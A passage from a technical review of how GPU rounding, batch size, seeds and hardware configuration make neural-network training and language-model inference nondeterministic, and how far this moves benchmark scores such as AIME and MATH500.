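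The 2.9-point range is also a worst case. Pham and colleagues trained a set of WRN-28-10 networks under each of 11 combinations of library versions. The accuracy range within a set averaged a little over 2 points, and the narrowest was 1.6. A range of 2 points among 16 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.57 points.

Most of what remains of the apparent tenfold gap, 2.9 against 0.28, probably comes from the size of the test set. Pham and colleagues split the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images into 7,500 for choosing the best epoch and 2,500 for the final score. If runs differ mainly in which images they get wrong, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images. A standard deviation of 0.57 points on 2,500 images would then be about 0.29 on the full 10,000, close to the 0.17 to 0.28 that Zhuang and colleagues found with another network.

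A later experiment suggests that the choice of optimizer also affects the variation. In *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision*, Eryılmaz, Koraş and colleagues (2024) trained 480 networks on three tasks. They repeated the training for each combination of five seeds and two optimizers, letting only the GPU's nondeterministic operations vary. On CIFAR-10, with 20 repeats per seed, the largest differences in accuracy were 0.4 to 0.7 points with SGD and 0.9 to 1.8 points with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Pham and colleagues used Adam for both of their CIFAR-10 networks, which may partly explain their wide ranges.

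The other two tasks that Eryılmaz and colleagues tested do not clearly support their conclusion that Adam is generally more sensitive to GPU randomness. For finding cracks in concrete, the largest differences were 0.2 to 0.7 points with Adam and 0.3 to 1.2 with SGD. For mammograms, they were 1.0 to 3.2 points with Adam and 2.2 to 4.8 with SGD.

The conclusion relies partly on a test of whether the average score of the nondeterministic runs differs from the score of one deterministic run. The deterministic run is repeatable, but its score is effectively one more draw from the same distribution, so a significant difference from the average is not surprising.

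### Whether the better run is a better network

Pham and colleagues suggest that practitioners who want the best model may be able to benefit from the variance by training several times and keeping the network that scores highest. Choosing a network that scores 80.2% over one that scores 77.3% helps only if the first would also do better on new images.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. After 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

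Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some networks were really better, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second. Choosing the highest-scoring run would therefore have improved accuracy by almost nothing.

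Jordan explains this with what the paper calls independent errors. Some images are easy and nearly every run gets them right, while others are close to a coin toss. Errors are independent if getting one image wrong doesn't change a run's chance of getting another wrong. In that case,

variance of test accuracy = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong.

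As an example, take a test of 1,000 images. Every run gets 900 of them right and has an even chance on each of the other 100. The average accuracy is 95%, and the variance is

100 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000² = 0.000025.

Taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. The best of 16 runs would typically score about 1.8 points higher than the worst, even though every run has the same expected accuracy of 95% on a new set of similar images. With 4,000 images in the same proportions, the standard deviation would fall to 0.25 points.

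In Jordan's runs, errors on different images were close to independent. For one pair of difficult images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. For the whole test set, the formula that assumes independence gives a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149.

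The small excess gives an estimate of how much the networks really differ in quality, which Jordan defines as accuracy on the whole distribution of images from which the test set was sampled. The estimated standard deviation is only 0.033 percentage points, and for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet it was 0.034.

The formula also shows how high churn can go with a tiny spread in accuracy. If the runs are separate draws, the chance that exactly one of two runs gets image i right is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Writing *d* for the average of this over all the images turns the formula into

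standard deviation = √(*d* / 2n).

The value of *d* can't be larger than churn, which also counts images on which both networks give different wrong answers. With Zhuang and colleagues' 14.68% churn on 50,000 images, the standard deviation of accuracy should be at most 0.12 points. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit change produced 10.6% churn on 10,000 images, so the standard deviation should be at most 0.23 points, and they measured 0.21.

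For two-class tasks, Jordan proves a formula that estimates the variance of test accuracy without repeated runs. The variance is roughly the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples, provided that the trained networks hardly differ in underlying quality and are well calibrated as a group. Good calibration means that if 30% of the networks label certain images "cat", about 30% of those images are cats. A classifier with a 10% error rate and 2,000 test examples would have a standard deviation of about √(0.1 / 4,000), or 0.5 percentage points. The formula closely matched the measured spread in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes.

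Jordan varied the seed but not the hardware, so applying the result to fixed-seed runs depends on the finding that rounding differences and new seeds lead to about the same family of networks. Jordan reproduced Summers and Dinneen's version of that finding, but only for some lengths of training. Nobody seems to have repeated the split-half test with GPU timing as the only source of variation.

Networks that haven't finished training can differ in quality from run to run. After four epochs, the accuracy of Jordan's classifier had a standard deviation of 0.56 points across runs, while independent errors would give 0.22. Jordan estimates a spread of 0.52 points in underlying accuracy at that stage, so differences between runs can carry over to new images.

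Fine-tuning can be unstable too. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, 1,000 times each, on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Across runs, the smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, while its underlying accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences in accuracy between runs, and training several times and keeping the best model would help.

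Real differences between runs also appear when the test images are unlike the training images. The ImageNet networks had an estimated spread of 0.257 points on hand-drawn sketches, more than seven times the spread on ordinary photographs. The choice of run therefore matters more when a developer uses a model on unfamiliar data.

### Classes and groups of people

Accuracy varies more between runs on small groups of test images than on the whole test set, partly because errors average out less over fewer images. Zhuang and colleagues found that, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the most variable class had a standard deviation four times that of overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the ratio was 23. A CIFAR-10 class contains a tenth of the test images, so independent errors alone would make its standard deviation about √10, or 3.2, times as large. A CIFAR-100 class contains a hundredth, which gives a factor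 of 10. The number of images therefore explains most of the effect in CIFAR-10 but less than half of it in CIFAR-100, although hard classes vary more than average and the ratio of 23 is for the most variable of 100 classes.

The variation in camel accuracy is harder to explain by independent errors on a small number of images. With 21 images, such errors can produce a standard deviation of at most 10.9 points, and only if each image has a 50% chance of being classified correctly. Pham and colleagues report 16.3 points. Even allowing for the fact that camels were chosen as the most extreme class, it looks as though some runs produced models that were worse at recognising camels in general, perhaps because they confused camels with another animal.

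To compare groups of people, Zhuang and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as hair colour. They trained ResNet-18 to detect an attribute that was rare among the men. Of the roughly 163,000 photographs, 1,387 showed a man with the attribute and 22,880 showed a woman with it. The false negative rate, the share of people with the attribute whom the network misses, had a standard deviation across runs 4.6 times as large for men as for everyone together. If the test photographs had the same proportions, the smaller number of men with the attribute would by itself make the standard deviation about 4.2 times as large.

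For older people, accuracy varied 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. Their share of the photographs would explain only a factor of about 2.1, so the network was probably also less stable for this group. Both results come from runs with ordinary software and seeds that were not fixed, so they show the total variation, not the part due to hardware.

Chance variation in a small group can still affect whether a model is approved, because the people who approve it have only a limited test to judge it on. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on reliable machine learning, describes a study that repeatedly trained models with the same seed and data. In some cases, one model met US legal thresholds for fairness on the test set while another violated them.

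Eryılmaz and colleagues scored networks on a mammogram task by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. Across ten runs with the same seed, AUC differed by as much as 4.77 points, and standard deviations ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 points. Even networks with the same average quality can classify some patients' scans differently.

### How much of the spread comes from the GPU

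Researchers often describe GPU randomness as a share of the total variation in accuracy. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained a 50-layer CIFAR-10 classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.01995 with one seed and 0.02699 with different seeds. The first is 74% of the second, so they concluded that GPU nondeterminism accounts for nearly 74% of the spread and dominates the other sources.

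Standard deviations don't divide into shares like this. When independent sources combine, their variances add, so the relevant ratio is

(0.01995 / 0.02699)² ≈ 0.55.

On that reading, the GPU accounts for 55% of the variance and the seeds for 45%. The seeds alone give a standard deviation of about 0.0182, which is 67% of the total, so the GPU's and seeds' shares of the standard deviation would add up to 141%. With 50 runs on each side, the 55% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 96%.

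The spread is also oddly large. If accuracy is a fraction, 0.01995 is 2 percentage points, far more than other researchers found for similar networks on these images. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.00302 for the loss, which would be typical for accuracy (0.3 points), so the two columns may have been swapped. If so, the ratio for accuracy is 0.87 and the share of the variance is 76%.

Even the corrected calculation assumes that the variances from different sources add up, and in deep networks they mostly don't. When Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 on the V100, the standard deviation was 0.28 points with the seed fixed and 0.25 with everything free to vary, so the same calculation would attribute 125% of the variance to the GPU. Morin and Willetts did show that fixing the seed left most of the spread in place, and the later studies found the same.

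### Fine-tuned language models

Training a large language model many times to measure how much its accuracy varies would be very expensive, and recent fixed-seed measurements come from fine-tuning. *AQLoRA* (2026) fine-tuned phi-1.5, a model with about 1.4 billion weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It averaged the model's scores on eight tests of commonsense reasoning and knowledge. The standard deviation of this average was 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds and 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed.

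This is the same pattern as in the image classifiers, but three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.12 to 1.5. In the same paper, a comparison of two fine-tuning methods with three seeds each gave standard deviations near 0.06, and the gap of 0.29 points between the methods seemed highly significant (p = 0.005). With six seeds, the standard deviations were near 0.35, and the gap, now 0.32 points, was no longer significant (p = 0.14).

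*DASH* (2026) measures how much gradients vary when the same attention calculation is repeated. Attention lets a language model combine information from different tokens, and training often uses nondeterministic kernels to compute its gradients. Across ten identical calculations, the largest deviations in the gradients were on the order of 10⁻⁴, and deterministic kernels reduced them to zero. These measurements don't show the effect on accuracy.

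Two other current studies vary the seed but never repeat one, so they can't show how much of the variation would remain with the seed fixed. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, used up to 15 seeds for each version of a classifier that flags unsafe prompts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed in a LoRA fine-tune of a 35-billion-weight model affected the results more than any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tried. That model routes each token through only some of its weights, and the paper leaves open whether this makes it less stable than a model that uses all of them.

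## Why a finished language model answers differently under different loads and machines

A language model's weights are fixed after training, so small differences can no longer build up from one training step to the next. The model can still answer the same question differently when the server is busy than when it is quiet, even under greedy decoding, because other people's requests affect the order in which the server adds numbers. The number and type of GPUs also affect this order.

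### How a server handles a request

A language model generates text one token at a time. To choose a token, the server runs the text so far through all the model's layers. This calculation, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. Under greedy decoding, the server picks the token with the highest logit, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass.

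In the first stage, called prefill, the server processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and caches some intermediate results. In the next stage, decode, each forward pass processes only one new token per request, because the cache holds the results needed from earlier tokens. One token is far too little work to keep a GPU busy, so the server runs many users' requests through the model together as a batch.

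*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes dynamic batching, in which the server admits new requests and removes completed ones between forward passes instead of waiting for a whole batch to finish. The server may also split a long prompt into chunks and process each chunk alongside other users' decode steps. The other requests in a batch can therefore change at every token, depending on when other people send their prompts and how long those prompts are.

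### Thread timing and batch size

In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab argued that the varying answers are not mainly caused by a GPU's threads finishing in random order and adding up their results in that order. That explanation is common. Yuan and colleagues, for example, wrote that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum, and He quoted a passage from their paper. As evidence against the explanation, the lab ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and got identical results, even though many threads ran at once each time.

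The order in which cores, or processing units, finish affects the result if a kernel uses atomic additions, but a language model's forward pass usually has none. There are often enough rows of numbers for each core to do whole sums by itself. When a kernel does split a sum between cores, it can store the partial sums and then add them in a fixed order, with little loss of speed.

Most of these kernels lack batch invariance. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a matrix with 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplied only the first row by the same second matrix. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The gap is this large because the test adds products of up to a million that mostly cancel out, which magnifies the rounding errors. The gap is the same every time on a given machine and software version, so random thread timing can't be the cause.

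This is why an answer can vary with the traffic even when every kernel repeats exactly. CPUs and TPUs have the same problem.

The explanation still applies to ordinary servers in late 2026. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a batch-invariant mode, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that users must turn on. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also calls varying batch size the largest source of nondeterminism, but it takes this claim from Thinking Machines Lab's post, so it isn't independent evidence.

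### Where the order of addition changes

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a kernel that adds a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a GPU with two cores. If the batch contains only this row, the kernel splits it to use both cores, and the result is (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch contains four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right, which gives ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*.

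In a language model, the operations that add numbers in this way are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

outputᵢ = weightᵢ × xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

for each token, where x₁ to xₙ are the numbers that represent the token. If there are at least as many tokens as cores, each core can add up the squares for whole tokens. With fewer tokens, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits the sum for one token between several of them.

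In a matrix multiplication, each number in the output is a sum of K products. The kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which would occupy only 64 of the 114 cores on one version of NVIDIA's H100. To use the others, the kernel can divide each sum's K products among several cores and then combine the partial sums, a method called split-K. During decode, the batch size sets one side of the output, so it affects the number of tiles and whether splitting is worthwhile.

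Batch size can also change which instructions the GPU's cores use. Tensor cores, the circuits that multiply blocks of matrices, have separate instructions for different block sizes, and these may add numbers in different orders. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

The sums in attention run over all the earlier tokens, so they grow with the text. During decode, each request has only one new token to process, so a small batch leaves most of the GPU idle. Kernels therefore often divide the cached tokens among cores (split-KV). With 1,000 cached tokens and four splits, each core handles 250.

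In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) print the code of an attention kernel that calculates the number of splits from the batch size. For long texts, its formula gives 64 splits for a batch of one request, 9 for eight requests, 2 for 64, and no splitting for 66 or more. They also examined 131 published kernels written by AI agents. Of the 83 to which batching was relevant, 19 gave results that changed with the batch.

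How a server splits a single prompt can also affect the answer. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, or five in total. If all 128 tokens arrive at once, it needs only four, so it groups the sums differently even though the text is the same.

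### More GPUs, or different ones

Large models often run on several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a part of every large weight matrix. For some matrices, each GPU produces its own share of the outputs and no sum crosses between GPUs. For others, each GPU has only some of the products that make up every output, so the GPUs have to add their partial results:

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C,

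where C is the number of GPUs. Two GPUs each add up half of the products, while eight GPUs each add up an eighth. Changing C regroups the sum even if the GPUs always combine their results in the same order. Putting whole layers on different GPUs doesn't have this effect, because it leaves every sum intact.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, always using the same random seed. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B produced a different text in each of the 12 configurations. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average only to 7.87 different texts per problem.

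This is close to the maximum of eight different texts expected from the finding that the kernels removed the effect of batch size on one or two GPUs but not on four or eight. One GPU and two GPUs would give one text each, and four and eight GPUs would give up to three each. Batch size probably has no effect with two GPUs because their total has only two parts, and a + b always equals b + a. With more GPUs, the order of addition matters, and the ring method, which GPUs also use to add gradients in training, adds the parts in different orders for different positions in the batch.

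Zhao and colleagues list which operations are sensitive to batch size and which are also sensitive to a request's position in a batch of fixed size.

| Operation | Same result at another batch size? | Same result at another position? |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | No | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication | No | Yes |
| Attention with split-KV | No | No |
| Attention without split-KV | Yes | Yes |
| Adding across GPUs in a ring | No | No |
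| Adding across GPUs in a fixed tree | Yes | Yes |

These properties depend on the implementation. For instance, some matrix multiplication kernels split the sums differently for different tiles, so with them a request's position also affects its result.

As in training, the type of GPU matters because libraries choose different kernels for different chips. Tensor cores also round differently from one NVIDIA generation to the next, in ways the company has not officially documented. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tested three models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding in BF16. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems produced different texts on at least one pair of GPU types among the A100, L40S and H100. When only the make-up of the batches varied on one GPU, 0% to 25% of the paired texts differed.

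These figures don't show that GPU type always matters more than load, because the first counts a problem if any of three GPU pairs disagrees, while the second counts single pairs. The batch size was also set to 32, and traffic on a public server can vary much more than that.

In the same study, tests that ran past midnight gave the model a different prompt because the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. This change alone produced up to 37.6% divergence between GPUs, which could easily be mistaken for a hardware effect.

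### From a rounding difference to another text

Yuan and colleagues describe a model that reached the same point in an answer under two configurations. In the first, it gave the next token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first and "have" in the second. The probability of "know" changed by about three percentage points, far more than a change in its last digit, because rounding differences pass through many layers before they reach the logits.

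A change of configuration flips the choice of token when it raises the runner-up's logit, relative to the leading token's, by more than the gap between them. A gap of 0.1 means the leading token is only about 1.1 times as probable as the runner-up, while a gap of 4 means it is about 55 times as probable.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports these gaps for 2.6 million generated tokens. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so most token choices were safe from being flipped. But about 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, and in BF16 changing the GPU type shifted the gap by a median of 0.063.

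For small gaps, the share of tokens with a gap below *x* was roughly ρ*x*, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. About half of all shifts favour the token that is already ahead, so the chance of a flip at any one token is roughly

p ≈ ½ × ρ × size of the shift,

and the chance of at least one flip in a text of L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With ρ = 0.1 and a shift of 0.063, the chance p of a flip at each token is about 0.3%, which gives a 27% chance of a flip within 100 tokens and a 96% chance within 1,000. The researchers' fuller version of this estimate, which uses the whole distribution of shifts, tended to overestimate the measured rate of divergence, with a median ratio of 1.5. The estimate also implies that more precise arithmetic makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If the shifts are ten times smaller, there are a tenth as many flips.

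Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are especially prone to this variation because they often produce thousands of tokens, and each one is another chance for a flip. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top candidates for the next token in these models often have nearly equal probabilities.

After a flip, each run continues from its own text, so the next difference in the logits reflects different words as well as rounding. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, processed 350 requests one at a time with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then repeated them with dynamic batching while new requests arrived at six per second. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But once they differed, most matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

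That comparison can make the texts look less alike than they are. It matches tokens by position, so one extra word near the start misaligns everything after it, even if the rest of the wording is the same.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) fed text from one system to another copy of the model and checked which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Both had the same preceding text at every position, so an early difference couldn't cause later ones. More than 98% of the tokens matched. The systems used random sampling with a shared seed, which shows that near-ties are a problem outside greedy decoding too. A common sampling method adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, but the two highest totals can still be almost equal.

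A few flipped tokens can produce many different texts. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times under greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. When naming his birthplace, 992 then continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

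If every split has two branches, turning one text into 80 takes 79 splits, so nearly all the variety came from later near-ties. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the differences on that server, although the test used one prompt and one model.

A flip changes the score only if it leads to an answer that the grader marks differently. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the sentence are true, and a grader who asked where Feynman was born could accept either. Mathematics tests usually grade only the final answer, and different working can lead to the same answer. Yuan and colleagues tested a seven-billion-weight reasoning model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In BF16, more than 90% of the texts diverged across configurations, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only about one percentage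 point.

### Variation that batch size does not explain

Thinking Machines Lab's claim that the forward pass has no atomic additions fits most systems but not all. Gond and colleagues agree, while Bao and colleagues call such additions "uncommon". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some libraries use atomic operations or other timing-dependent methods for speed. For example, some implementations of split-K add the partial sums in a fixed order, while others use atomic additions.

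vLLM's documentation gives a concrete case. Its normal kernel for models fine-tuned with LoRA uses atomic additions in one step. The batch-invariant mode replaces them with eight partial sums in a fixed order. On a server that uses the normal kernel, the thread-timing explanation is partly right, and the same batch could give different results twice.

Automatic kernel selection, which can make training runs differ, can also give a server different kernels after a restart. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that repeating the selection on the same GPU changed the kernel chosen for one of nine matrix shapes.

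In mixture-of-experts models, near-ties also matter in routing. Some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last spot among those few, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. A different set of weights then processes the token, so the change is no longer tiny.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same texts through a program for serving models and one for training them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, about 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a smaller model without experts. When the training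 program reused the serving program's choice of experts, the divergence fell to 0.00075.

Routing therefore caused most of the extra disagreement. But two separate programs differ in more ways than two batch sizes on one server do, so the 10% figure doesn't show how many routing decisions would change with traffic. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) found the same weakness during training, where a model without experts was far more stable than a mixture-of-experts model of the same active size.

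Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, also uses a mixture of experts. Routing may have contributed to its 80 different texts, but only by amplifying rounding differences that began elsewhere. It can't have been a separate source of randomness there, because batch-invariant kernels made all the texts identical.

In some mixture-of-experts systems, other users' requests can affect an answer even when the arithmetic is exact. Karvonen and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that limits on how many tokens an expert can take may make a token's route depend on what else is in the batch. If other users' tokens fill an expert, a token that would have gone there has to go to another expert or skip that one without a replacement.

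Random sampling can also make a model's answer depend on the batch. If the server draws random numbers for the batch as a whole, a request may get different numbers when its position in the batch changes, even if its logits stay the same. Gond and colleagues report that PyTorch's standard sampling function has this kind of problem. SGLang, another program for serving models, offers a replacement that generates the noise from each request's own seed.

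## How far rounding differences move language-model benchmark scores

Flipped tokens can change how a grader marks some answers, but a mark gained on one question can cancel a mark lost on another. A change of configuration could therefore alter every answer without changing the average score over many runs. Some benchmark studies count the texts that change, others measure how far the score of a single run moves, and a few come close to testing whether the average moves.

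### Twelve configurations under greedy decoding

Yuan and colleagues made the most detailed of these measurements. They tested four models with seven or eight billion weights on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 500 problems of MATH500, and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, are reasoning models and could use up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, give shorter answers and had a limit of 2,048 tokens.

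The researchers ran each model on each test under 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in all three number formats, always with greedy decoding. Each cell below gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, in the order BF16 / FP16 / FP32.

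| Test | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 1.67 / 1.28 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.92 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
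| LiveCodeBench, hard | 1.19 / 1.98 / 0.42 | 2.15 / 1.90 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 0.65 / 0 / 0 |

In FP32, the standard deviation was below 0.8 points in every case. The paper prints some standard deviations of zero as numbers like 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ because of rounding error. In BF16, each reasoning model varied more than either of the other two models on every test.

The texts changed far more than the scores. On MATH500, the Qwen-based reasoning model produced at least two different texts for 99.6% of problems in BF16, 86.0% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives 2.2% for FP32. By either figure, FP32 is much more stable, but it doesn't guarantee identical texts. On the hard programming problems, 24% of this model's answers and 30% of the Llama-based reasoning model's answers still diverged in FP32.

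The length of the answers changed too. For the Qwen-based reasoning model on AIME 2024, the number of tokens in the answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of 9,190 in BF16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B in BF16 it was only 211. Yuan and colleagues point out that this variation is a problem for research on shortening models' reasoning, which has to compare lengths. Such research usually uses the average length over a whole test, which varies less. If the 30 problems vary independently, the average has a standard deviation of 9,190 / √30, or about 1,700 tokens. If a method appeared to save 1,000 tokens per problem in a comparison of one run with it and one without, the whole saving could be due to chance.

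### Nine points on thirty problems

The 9.15 points for AIME 2024 became the paper's best-known result. The abstract describes it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* repeats that accuracy "varies by up to 9%". The figure is a standard deviation, though the wording could suggest the gap between the best and worst runs, which was much wider. On the A100s alone, the six BF16 scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. On four L40S GPUs, three runs that differed only in batch size had a standard deviation of 13.47 points, which means the highest and lowest scores were at least 23.3 points apart.

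However, AIME 2024 has so few problems that each is worth 3.33 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation of 1.04 points is about five problems. Changing the configuration therefore moved the number of correct answers more on MATH500, even though the spread in percentage points was smaller.

Yuan and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their suggestion that the effect grows with problem difficulty. The Qwen-based reasoning model's scores had standard deviations of 1.67, 2.28 and 1.19 points on the easy, medium and hard programming problems. It solved only about 6% of the hard ones, so its score on them had little room to fall.

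If a model had an even chance of solving each of the 30 problems and its errors were independent, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.13 percentage points, almost the same as the measured 9.15.

Coin flips give an upper limit for this kind of noise, because a real model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) report a more realistic figure in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran the same model on AIME 2024 ten times with random sampling, using a different seed each time, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The figures of 9.15 and 6.3 are not clearly different, because a standard deviation from 12 runs is uncertain by about a fifth and one from ten runs by about a quarter.

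Changing the configuration under greedy decoding thus seems to change the score about as much as drawing a new sample from the model. The results give no sign that one machine is better than another. The published standard deviations imply that the average scores on the A100 and the L40S differed by about 5 points, roughly one standard error.

This also helps to explain why FP16 is less of an improvement than its finer rounding would suggest. Its rounding steps are eight times smaller than those of BF16, and in the Qwen-based reasoning model the probability of the leading token varied six to eight times less across configurations. Yet the spread in its AIME accuracy fell only from 9.15 to 5.74 points. In three of the 20 comparisons in the table, FP16 actually varied more than BF16:

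- the Llama-based reasoning model on AIME 2024 (6.00 against 4.60);
- the Qwen-based reasoning model on MATH500 (1.12 against 1.04);
- the Qwen-based reasoning model on the hard programming problems (1.98 against 1.19).

The likely reason is that FP16 still changed at least 86% of the reasoning models' texts on every test. Once a text has diverged, the size of the rounding difference that caused it no longer matters. Both formats change nearly every text, so either one can show the larger spread by chance. But on MATH500, FP16 left more than 60% of the short-answer models' texts unchanged in all 12 configurations and cut the spread in their accuracy by more than half.

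The zeros for FP32 mean that a score can be repeated on other machines, which is useful for checking someone's work, but they don't make the score a more precise estimate of the model's ability. The Qwen-based reasoning model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 under every FP32 configuration. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling instead of greedy decoding and averaged many runs, the same model scored about 54%. Part of the gap may come from greedy decoding, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures generally gave better accuracy. But the 43.3% also comes from a single attempt at only 30 problems.

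### Whether configuration adds to sampling noise

Many researchers avoid greedy decoding and report pass@1 averaged over several randomly sampled runs. Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding affects these scores too, adding variance "beyond the intended randomness", and that BF16 may require substantially more runs for the same statistical confidence.

Their evidence comes from six configurations on A100s, which combine two or four GPUs with the same three batch sizes. For each configuration, they averaged AIME 2024 scores over 16 runs and, separately, over 64 runs. The table below gives the standard deviation of those averages across the six configurations in percentage points, again in the order BF16 / FP16 / FP32.

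| Model | Average of 16 runs | Average of 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.72 / 0.83 / 1.18 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.74 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.51 / 1.88 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 / 0.23 / 0.78 | 0.42 / 0.29 / 0.13 |

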